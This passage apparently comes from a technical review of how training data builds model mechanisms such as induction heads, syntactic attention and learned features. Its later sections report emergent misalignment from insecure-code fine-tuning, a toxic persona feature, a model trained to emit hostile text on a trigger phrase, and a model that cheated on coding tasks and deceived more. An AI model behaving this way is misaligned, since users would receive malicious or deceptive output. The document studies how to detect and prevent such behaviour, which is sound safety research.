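Their abstract reports that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction-head activity. The detailed results support this only for the two smaller sizes, where induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier and were slightly more numerous. At a billion parameters, by contrast, the model trained on natural text alone had 12 heads with a positive induction score, compared with 6 for the model given forward snippets, and its heads appeared in earlier layers. Reversed snippets produced few, if any, backward-copying heads at any size.

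The extra activity in the smaller models brought no clear benefit, and scores on standard few-shot benchmarks hardly changed. The average scores on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, were as follows.

| Model size | Natural text only | Forward snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| 0.5B | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| 1B | 20.0% | 15.2% |

More than half of these tasks have their answer in the prompt, so practice at copying could well have helped. But the snippets only teach a model to continue an exact sequence, while choosing the first of three words also requires it to work out from the examples which word to copy.

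The natural-text models also predicted ordinary text better at every size, so the lower scores may be partly due to the snippets replacing some of that text. At a billion parameters, the models trained with snippets had fewer induction heads and also performed worse, so the heads and the behaviour changed in the same direction. They diverged only in the smaller models, and at 0.13 billion parameters the scores were so close to zero that a benefit would have been hard to see.

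### Whether the extra heads do any work

Sabry and Belz also removed the heads with the highest induction scores and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads. The table shows the change in the average score on the 19 tasks, relative to each intact model.

| Model size | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Forward snippets, induction heads removed | Forward snippets, random heads removed |
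|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing the highest-scoring heads did the most harm in the models trained only on natural text, even when Sabry and Belz compared them with models trained with the other two kinds of snippet. They conclude that natural text produces a few heads that the model depends on, whereas the snippets produce redundant ones. They summarise this as the difference between eliciting a mechanism and making it "load-bearing".

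The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A fall of 22.6% from a score of 5.3% is only 1.2 percentage points, and removing random heads from the same model raised the score by 0.9 points. With the random control subtracted from each result, the natural-text model is the more dependent one at 0.13 billion and 1 billion parameters, but the order reverses at 0.5 billion (10.4% against 14.1%). The subtraction is also noisy, so the difference at 0.5 billion is best treated as unproven.

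The ablation also removed many heads that do hardly any induction. Sabry and Belz removed the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one, which in these models always means exactly one per layer. Only three of the 12 heads removed from the smallest natural-text model had a positive induction score, and 12 of the 30 removed from the largest did. Removing only the heads with positive scores would give a better estimate of how much the model depends on induction.

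### Which links hold

The hypothesis is that repetition in the data causes induction heads to form, that these heads copy, and that copying or something like it produces in-context learning in general. The experiments address different parts of this hypothesis.

| Experiment | Data to heads | Heads to copying | Heads to few-shot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAPAX | Supported, with a random control | Supported: both fell | Broken as a requirement when the answer isn't in the prompt |
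| Bi-Induct | Supported at two sizes, reversed at the largest | Not tested separately | More heads brought no clear gain, though removing them did harm |
| Parallel phrases | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured, though the data clearly mattered |

The first two links are well supported. HAPAX adds a proper control to the evidence that models need to train on predictable repeats to form many strong induction heads. The models trained with masking also lost most of their ability to copy. But the masking could have weakened copying through other heads, because it penalised copying by any mechanism.

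The third link, from induction heads to in-context learning, fails in its strong form. Models whose training leaves them with only one strong induction head can still learn from a few examples to give a past tense or a translation, and function-vector heads are a better candidate for the mechanism behind this. A weaker form still holds, since induction heads help with some few-shot tasks, especially those whose answers are in the prompt. The loss-based score can't distinguish the two forms, so an experiment that credits data with in-context learning through induction heads also has to measure performance on few-shot tasks.

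## Blocking or forcing the mechanism while the data stay the same

Şahin and colleagues weakened induction heads by masking copyable tokens, but this also trained their models not to copy by any other means. Most changes to training data have this problem, because the same text can affect many parts of a model. To test whether the heads themselves matter, researchers can keep the data the same and change the mechanism while the model trains. If the behaviour then appears earlier, later or not at all compared with an unaltered model, the text can't be the reason, because both models trained on the same text.

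This also differs from switching off a head in a finished model. A finished model has no chance to adapt, so it may fail after losing a part it doesn't really need. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compares such parts to the human tailbone, because a component may lose its function during training but remain so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage. A model trained without the component from the start can't come to depend on it but, like the HAPAX models, may learn a substitute.

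### Induction in a single layer

The earliest of these experiments made the mechanism easier to form. Olsson and colleagues made a separate previous-token head unnecessary by using "smeared keys", which mix each key with the one before it:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1).

Each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. If s is 0.2, the new key at "urs" is mostly the key for the preceding "D", so a head at a later "D" can attend to "urs" without relying on an earlier layer.

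Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models, with and without smeared keys, on the same text of about 10 billion tokens in the same order. With smeared keys, the sudden improvement in in-context learning appeared even in the one-layer model, and it came earlier in the two-layer model than in the ordinary two-layer model.

The one-layer result also weakens the alternative explanation that in-context learning improves when models learn to combine successive attention layers, because a one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first.

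Smeared keys add a route instead of closing one, so they don't push the model to find a substitute. But they give every head information about the previous token, and a head could use it for something other than induction, such as recognising two-word phrases. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where induction may be only one of several mechanisms. They also trained each model only once, and their loss-based score can rise through copying alone.

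A later paper, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, describes a simplified transformer in which training adjusts 19 numbers, three of which make up the induction head. When the researchers held the other 16 fixed, the head still emerged, slightly sooner than usual, so in that setting, at least, nothing else has to form first.

### Supplying parts of the circuit

Singh and colleagues intervened on individual steps of the induction circuit. Their two-layer model receives two drawings, each followed by a label, and must label a third drawing that matches one of the first two. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model can't memorise them. It first reaches 50% accuracy by guessing between the two labels, then improves abruptly as induction heads form.

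Singh and colleagues switched off all but one of the eight second-layer heads throughout training, and repeated this for each head. Every head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, though more slowly than all eight together. If a researcher blocked only the strongest head, the remaining heads would therefore still learn the task, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the behaviour didn't depend on induction.

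In their main experiment, Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head and clamped parts of the circuit, which means they overwrote chosen activations with ideal values throughout training while the rest of the model learned as usual.

They expected the parts of the circuit to hold one another back. In a simplified version of their argument, three parts have strengths a, b and c, the circuit's output is abc, and training minimises ½(1 − abc)². Then

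rate at which a grows = (1 − abc) × bc.

If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already at 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as high. Parts that learn smoothly by themselves can therefore produce a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement when they have to learn together.

| What the researchers supplied | What the model still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
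| Nothing | The whole circuit | Abruptly, over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention only | Everything else | Much as before |
| The previous-token head's full output | Matching and copying | Abruptly, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | After a short plateau, over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head's output and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |
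| The previous-token head's output and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts set the timing: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy. Supplying the right attention pattern to a previous-token head hardly helped, because the model still had to learn to pass the information on and read it in the next layer. Smeared keys make both steps unnecessary, which may explain why they affected the timing more clearly.

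Forcing a mechanism can also slow learning severely, as it did when Singh and colleagues made every first-layer head attend to the previous token. They suspect that some of those heads normally help the model learn to copy.

They clamped activations because fixing the weights gave misleading results. A new model learned much faster when its first layer came from a trained run with the same random starting weights as its own than when it came from a run with different ones. Trained heads in different runs write the same information in different directions, and the second layer has to learn to read it. So in an experiment that removes data and then restores the mechanism, a transplanted head could fail because the new model can't read its output, even if the mechanism is the right one.

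Clamping throughout training also gave a different result from testing saved checkpoints. When Singh and colleagues inserted a perfect matching pattern into checkpoints from a normal run, copying seemed to emerge abruptly, but in the clamped run it developed smoothly. A checkpoint from a normal run shows how far copying had developed while the other parts were still limiting it.

### Suppressing grammatical attention

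Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its heads attend between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. This syntactic attention rises abruptly during normal training, and soon afterwards the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

To test the connection, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

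new loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words).

For each linked pair, the added term uses the largest attention weight that any head gives it. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model picks the better of two sentences, so guessing would score 50%. The language tasks are from GLUE, a standard set on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

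| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Language tasks | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 75% |

Models with suppressed syntactic attention still scored well above 50% on grammar. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability, but that is too strong as a general statement. After 300,000 steps the suppressed models scored 62%, compared with 75% for the normal models, so suppression did more than delay the ability. Promoting syntactic attention didn't improve grammar at 100,000 steps and made the other results much worse.

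Observation alone would not have revealed the connection, because the strength of syntactic attention didn't correlate with grammar scores across 25 public BERT models that differed only in their random seeds.

The suppressed models found another way to reduce their loss, which dropped abruptly at about 6,000 steps, before syntactic attention would normally appear. They also became better at using distant words. The researchers regard this as a competing strategy, so the suppressed models differ from the normal ones in more than the missing mechanism.

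The researchers tested this by lifting the suppression at different times. After 3,000 steps of suppression, syntactic attention rose sooner and more sharply than in normal training, and the small advantage in loss had disappeared by step 300,000. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the rise, and the longest suppression prevented it. Models did worst when the suppression was lifted while the competing strategy was forming. A temporary block can therefore have a lasting effect if it gives the competing strategy time to become established.

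The timing also provides the best evidence for a causal link. The improvement in grammar came after the rise in syntactic attention, however far the researchers shifted that rise. If grammar depended on an unrelated mechanism, there would be no reason for its improvement to shift too.

The researchers acknowledge that the intervention may still have been too broad. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty may also discourage attention to nearby words in general. The suppressed models did attend less to nearby words. Penalising attention between equally close but unlinked words would help separate the two effects.

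### A component whose role reverses

Even without retraining, the effect of an intervention can depend on when researchers make it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how models finish sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should name Mary. Early in training, many models favour John, the repeated name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model chose correctly only 31.7% of the time, although its loss on ordinary text was still falling. It later became highly accurate.

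Dahiya and Blondin measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. In two independently trained GPT-2 models, they replaced the first MLP's output with its output on a matching sentence in which no name repeats. They also found the head in each finished model that suppresses the repeated name most, and replaced its output with an average.

| | Run 1, step 1,500 | Run 1, end | Run 2, step 1,500 | Run 2, end |
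|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | −1.475 | 3.408 | −1.741 | 3.647 |
| Change from replacing the MLP output | +1.123 | −4.081 | +1.472 | −4.607 |
| Change from replacing the suppressing head's output | −0.002 | −1.928 | −0.002 | −1.506 |

The MLP's output harms the prediction at step 1,500 but is essential to it at the end of training. More detailed tests on Pythia suggest this is because copying heads raise the repeated name's score early on, when nothing counteracts them, and a suppressing head later uses information about the repetition to lower that score. In the 160-million-parameter model, the share of this head's attention on the second "John" rose from less than 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000.

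Dahiya and Blondin also forced the later mechanism into the early model. They copied the suppressing head's final weights into the step-2,000 checkpoint, which raised the score from −0.753 to 0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value. Copying the final weights of eight randomly chosen heads didn't raise the score. Because the weights came from the same training run, copying them avoided much of the mismatch that Singh and colleagues found between runs.

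These reversals make it risky to pair a circuit from a finished model with text from early in training. Suppose researchers find the suppressing head in the finished model and credit its behaviour to text from step 1,500, when the head did almost nothing. If removing the text changes the final behaviour, the text may have acted by strengthening the repetition signal that the head later used. A score computed only on the head's weights could miss that effect.

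Measuring behaviour at step 1,500 could mislead in the opposite direction, because text that strengthened the repetition signal would seem harmful even if it helped build something the final circuit needs. Barez and colleagues make the general point that an explanation confirmed at one checkpoint may not hold at another. Researchers should therefore repeat the ablations at the checkpoints where they score the text, then follow both the component and the behaviour to the end of training.

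Dahiya and Blondin edited saved checkpoints without training them further, so their results can't show why copying develops first. Suppression may be useful only once the model has something to suppress, or the order may come from the data. They note that deciding between these explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training.

### Changing the data and the mechanism together

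In their matching task, Singh and colleagues found that increasing either the number of characters or the number of labels in the training data made the induction heads form later. They then repeated these changes with parts of the circuit clamped. When the model had only matching left to learn, more characters slowed it down but more labels didn't. When it had only copying left to learn, the reverse was true.

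The clamps let the researchers trace each delay to a particular step in the circuit, which they couldn't have done by changing the data alone. When they supplied only the previous-token head's output, both changes slowed learning, which hid the difference between them, so the choice of clamp mattered. But both changes affected properties of a whole artificial dataset, so the experiment doesn't test whether particular passages build a circuit.

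Sabry and Belz also varied both the data and the heads, but they removed the heads only after training. Their design therefore shows what the finished models relied on, not how the behaviour would have developed without those heads.

The equivalent experiment for credited passages would need four kinds of run, with and without the passages, and with induction free to form or blocked throughout training. If the passages affect the behaviour only through induction, removing them should make no difference in the blocked models. The block would have to cover every head that could take over, since any one of Singh and colleagues' eight heads could learn the task alone. If removing the passages still changed the behaviour, the passages must affect it by another route, although that route might exist only because of the block. Ablating the same components in the unblocked models would show whether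 those models also use that route.

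## Extending the test from attention heads to learned features

Most components in the experiments so far were attention heads. Many traits that developers worry about, such as flattery or malice, have not been traced to any head, so researchers look for features instead. Features are harder to test because a researcher has to find the same feature again in the retrained model, and because fine-tuning may only strengthen a feature that already existed.

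Chen and colleagues applied their attribution method to features only as an illustration, scoring training passages for two sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. The top passages were full of LaTeX mathematics for one feature and line breaks for the other. They didn't retrain the model without these passages, so the examples show that the passages resemble what the features respond to but don't show that training on them produced the features.

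### Finding the same feature again

Researchers can run the repeated-token test on every head in a new model and see which ones pass, but they have no such test for a sparse-autoencoder feature. The feature is an entry in a dictionary that the autoencoder learned for one model, and a second autoencoder trained on the same model learns a partly different dictionary.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested in image models whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its closest match from an autoencoder trained with another random seed. Removing the match nearly reproduced the original effect for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the setting. Both autoencoders described the same model, so matching is probably harder in a retraining experiment, where the model changes too. Li could more accurately predict which matches would reproduce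 the effect by comparing what the features contributed to the layer than by comparing their directions.

Researchers can avoid the dictionary by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept from a model's activations. They should train a new probe for each retrained model, because an old one can miss a concept that is still there. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains why removing the direction a probe reads may not remove the concept. Suppose one number in the activations holds the concept plus some noise, and another holds the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first. Removing the direction this probe reads leaves the sum of the two numbers, which still contains the concept, so a different probe could partly recover it.

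Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) ran an early retraining test in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They trained image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet and scored the training images for their effect on the concept of snakes and the concept of a boundary between a finely detailed region and a smooth one. They then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the networks and trained new probes, which detected both concepts as well as before.

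Konz and colleagues conclude that concepts form from many examples rather than a special few. That is plausible, since the attribution scores were similar across examples of a concept, but the test could easily have missed a change. The probes for the boundary concept had only 20 test images, so each one counted for five percentage points of accuracy. The researchers still trained the snake probes on all the original snake images, including any they had withheld from the network. A network that had seen few snakes might still have learned enough about scales and curves for such a probe to succeed.

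### Following features across checkpoints

Crosscoders make it possible to compare features between models without matching separate dictionaries. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several models at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and 32 of Pythia-6.9B. Leaving aside a constant, the crosscoder approximates the activations at checkpoint t as

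sum over features i of fᵢ(x) × dᵢ(t).

Here fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is on text x, which is the same at every checkpoint, while the direction dᵢ(t) can change between checkpoints. The length of dᵢ(t) measures the feature's strength, because the training penalty shrinks dᵢ(t) at checkpoints where the feature does nothing useful.

Ge and colleagues checked this measure by training probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. Probes tended to have lower error when the feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.867. The crosscoder supplied the labels for these probes, so the check supports using length as a measure of strength but can't show that the crosscoder found the right features.

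Some features existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and then lasted for most of training. Feature directions also turned sharply around that step, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier directions. A researcher who takes a direction from a finished model and looks for it at step 500 could therefore miss an early form of the feature.

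The features also formed at different times from the heads. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Chen and colleagues saw induction heads form within the first 2,000 steps of smaller Pythia models. Features counted as induction features if they responded to the second A in A B … A B but not the first, which is a different criterion from the prefix-matching score. Scoring training data only from the steps when the heads formed might miss the text that built these features.

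A single crosscoder trained on both the original and retrained models would suit a cross-level test. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints and found that more dictionary entries went unused when the checkpoints were further apart in training, so it would be best to compare the two models at the same step. Some crosscoders also make a shared feature look as if only one model has it, which would make a failed removal seem to have worked, so a fresh probe would be a useful second check.

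### Strengthening a feature that already exists

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the features responsible. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, then compared the features' average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code.

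They used steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, to test the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

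The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones and measured the feature's activity and the model's misalignment. The feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Varying the share of bad data is more informative than comparing all the data with none. It suggests that the feature has to rise past some level before the behaviour changes, or that something else has to change as well. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks fits the same pattern. The feature was more active, but the model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although it deceived more on other tests. The team regards the feature as a possible early warning. But the mixtures alone can't show that the feature caused the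 later misalignment, because the researchers didn't suppress the feature while they raised the share of bad data.

The autoencoder was trained on pre-training data, so this method finds features that were already in its dictionary and became stronger. It could miss a feature that fine-tuning created, but strengthening is the likelier explanation here. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for several personas from checkpoints of OLMo 3 and found usable ones after about 0.22% of pre-training. These early directions could still steer the finished instruction-following model. Removing fine-tuning examples can therefore test what strengthened a persona, but testing what created it would require changing the text at the beginning of pre-training.

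### Scoring data against a concept

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) use a feature to choose which data to change. They keep the usual influence formula but replace the loss on a test answer with the activation along a concept direction, v, much as Chen and colleagues did for attention heads. This is meant to avoid crediting examples that merely share words with the test answer. In one case, a model's answer about violent revenge also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms and tax relief, whereas the concept scores pointed to examples about crime and conspiracy theories.

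They then simplify the formula until it needs no gradients:

1. Ignore the curvature of the loss.
2. Ignore how the test text and the training text each depend on the weights. The score then only compares v with the loss gradient at the activations.
3. Replace that gradient with the difference between the model's activations on the training response and on its own response to the same prompt.
4. Leave out the model's own response.

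Step 3 gives the projection difference:

score = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)],

where a is the activation. Anthropic introduced this score in its 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy, and used it to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model the trait. Step 4 gives a cruder score called the vector filter. An example with invented numbers shows what the last step loses. The first two columns of numbers give the projection of each response on the "evil" direction.

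| Training example | Training response | Model's own response | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The vector filter ranks A first, although the model already answers that prompt in the same way and has little to learn from it.

Kowal and colleagues overstate the accuracy of these scores by calling them first-order approximations. The first two steps replace large matrices with the identity matrix, and there is no bound on the resulting error. But the scores are much faster to compute. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter and 142 with the projection difference, compared with 1,170 for the full method, which also needs time to estimate the curvature that this figure leaves out. The faster scores also need only the original model, so developers can use them before any fine-tuning.

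### Retraining on the selected examples

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school mathematics problems. They removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained the models, and had another language model judge how evil or sycophantic the retrained models' answers were.

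Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the trait scores substantially. The full method did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The scores that take less compute often did as well, but were much less reliable when the training data had little in common with the test questions, as with the mathematics problems.

Kowal and colleagues got their most striking result by keeping only the top-ranked examples. For insecure code, they report an "evil" score of about 1% after training on the full dataset and about 10% after training on this subset. Some of this increase may come from the higher concentration of bad examples. Half of the full dataset was insecure code, and GPT-4o didn't become misaligned until about three quarters of its training examples were insecure. A good ranking would raise the insecure share well above half. Retraining on an equal number of insecure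 examples chosen at random would show whether the method also identifies the most harmful ones.

These results look better than those of Rosser and Lee, who found that deleting data by influence score barely outperformed deleting it at random. But the models and data differ, and Rosser and Lee's comparison with random deletion is stricter than a comparison with the full dataset.

Kowal and colleagues also tested ordinary data, using the human-written conversations in OpenAssistant. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 model on the full dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This result is useful for choosing data, but the evil score also rose with the amount of data, so the smaller dataset may account for part of the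 difference.

The outcome in all these experiments was the judge's score. Kowal and colleagues don't report measuring the concept direction again in the retrained models, so the selected data may have changed the behaviour without changing the direction used to select them.

A smaller experiment in the same paper concerns features that fine-tuning did create. The researchers trained a 33-million-parameter model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They found features specific to the new behaviour by comparing crosscoders trained before and after fine-tuning. Influence scores for these features separated the trigger examples from ordinary ones well, with an average precision of up to 0.946 out of 1. The researchers knew which examples contained the trigger, so this is a fair test of retrieval, but they didn't remove the retrieved examples and retrain.

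### Adding the documents credited to a feature

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, come closer to a full cross-level test. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful advice and found 25 features that caused misalignment when used for steering. Steering with the strongest, in Gemma 3, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

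Vetter and colleagues wanted to know what kind of pre-training text these features came from. The developers of the four models haven't published their training data, so the team used a million web documents from an open corpus. For each of 23 features, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activity. Many of the top documents were about villains, domination or abuse, while those for sarcasm features were more alike in tone than in subject.

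They then fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for one of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight it was among the 200 features whose activity rose most. This is good evidence that the documents can strengthen the features, but the controls with random documents measured misalignment, not feature activity. Any fine-tuning on raw web text might make a model sound less like an assistant, which could strengthen many of these features together.

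Training on the documents didn't produce the behaviour. Models trained on the raw documents often produced something like a web page instead of an answer. For three of the features, Vetter and colleagues also had a language model write a suitable prompt for each document and clean up the text while keeping its meaning and tone. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. They got a clearer effect by training on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote using the documents only as inspiration.

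| Source of the new pairs | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents credited to the model's own feature | 10.42% | 6.25% |
| Random documents | 3.96% | 3.75% |

The figures are misalignment rates at the highest of three learning rates. The random-document control shows that the procedure produces some misalignment whatever text it starts from. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with the credited documents. Pairs based on one Gemma model's feature also affected the other model, so the content responsible isn't specific to one dictionary.

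The raw documents raised the feature without producing coherent misalignment, much as the 5% mixtures did in GPT-4o. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may connect an existing persona to the assistant's role, which would explain why question-and-answer pairs produce misalignment and web pages don't. But the format and the machine-written style changed together, so either could be responsible. Testing human-written answers in the same format would help separate the two.

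The experiment also can't show that these documents created the features. Strong activity means a feature responds to a document, and a feature can respond strongly to text the model never trained on. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pre-training, which they couldn't afford.

### Blocking a feature during fine-tuning

Researchers can also keep the data the same and intervene on the feature, as others have done with attention heads. One method from the persona-vector work adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning. The added vector already supplies what the data would otherwise train the model to produce, so training pushes the weights less toward the trait. Concept ablation fine-tuning, developed by Casademunt and colleagues, removes the directions of unwanted concepts while the model trains.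 If either method prevents a trait that the same data would normally produce, the data probably produces the trait through that direction.

The result of blocking a feature can depend on where researchers block it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a group of persona directions from the activations reduced misalignment, but removing them from the weight gradients had no effect. The second method limits how each update can change the weights but doesn't hold the activations at zero, so the persona could still become active. A block that leaves the behaviour unchanged is therefore evidence against the feature's role only if researchers confirm that the feature's activation stayed low.

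The paper also describes a result from other researchers in a 32-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code strengthened the persona direction when training updated only a small set of added weights, but not when it updated all the weights. Training on the credited data may therefore strengthen a feature under one method but not another. Most of the experiments on open models updated only added weights.

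### Which measurements each study made

| Study | Data changed | Feature measured again | Behaviour measured again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, autoencoder features | No | No | No |
| Konz and colleagues | Credited images removed | Yes, with new probes | Not reported |
| Ge and colleagues | No | Yes, at 32 checkpoints | Yes, on simple language tasks |
| Kowal and colleagues | Selected examples removed or kept | Not reported | Yes |
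| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | Share of bad examples varied | Yes | Yes |
| Vetter and colleagues | Credited documents added | Yes | Yes |
| Persona steering and concept ablation | No | Controlled by the researchers | Yes |

Two of the studies fill all three columns, but their measurements aren't fully independent. Vetter and colleagues chose documents because they activated a feature, trained the model to produce those documents, and then found that the feature was more active. That result is close to what anyone would expect, and it is informative mainly because they measured the increase on 44 separate questions rather than on the documents themselves. The misalignment rate is a more independent outcome, since a judge scored the answers without using the feature.

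The circularity in the GPT-4o study comes from how the team chose the feature. They picked the toxic persona feature partly because its activity rose in misaligned models on a set of 44 questions, then reported that this rise perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones on the same questions. Some of that separation is due to the selection. The rise at 5% bad data is less vulnerable to this objection, because a feature chosen for being active in strongly misaligned models won't necessarily respond to so little bad data.

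Kowal and colleagues do not use the feature in the final measurement, but they use the same judge before and after retraining. For the gradient-based scores, they took the fine-tuned model's answers to the evaluation questions and used those the judge had rated highest for the trait to score the training data. The judge then rated the retrained models in the same way. A ranking could therefore succeed partly by finding data that affect this judge's ratings on these questions. New questions and a second judge would test that, and a new probe in each retrained model would provide the missing measurement of the feature.
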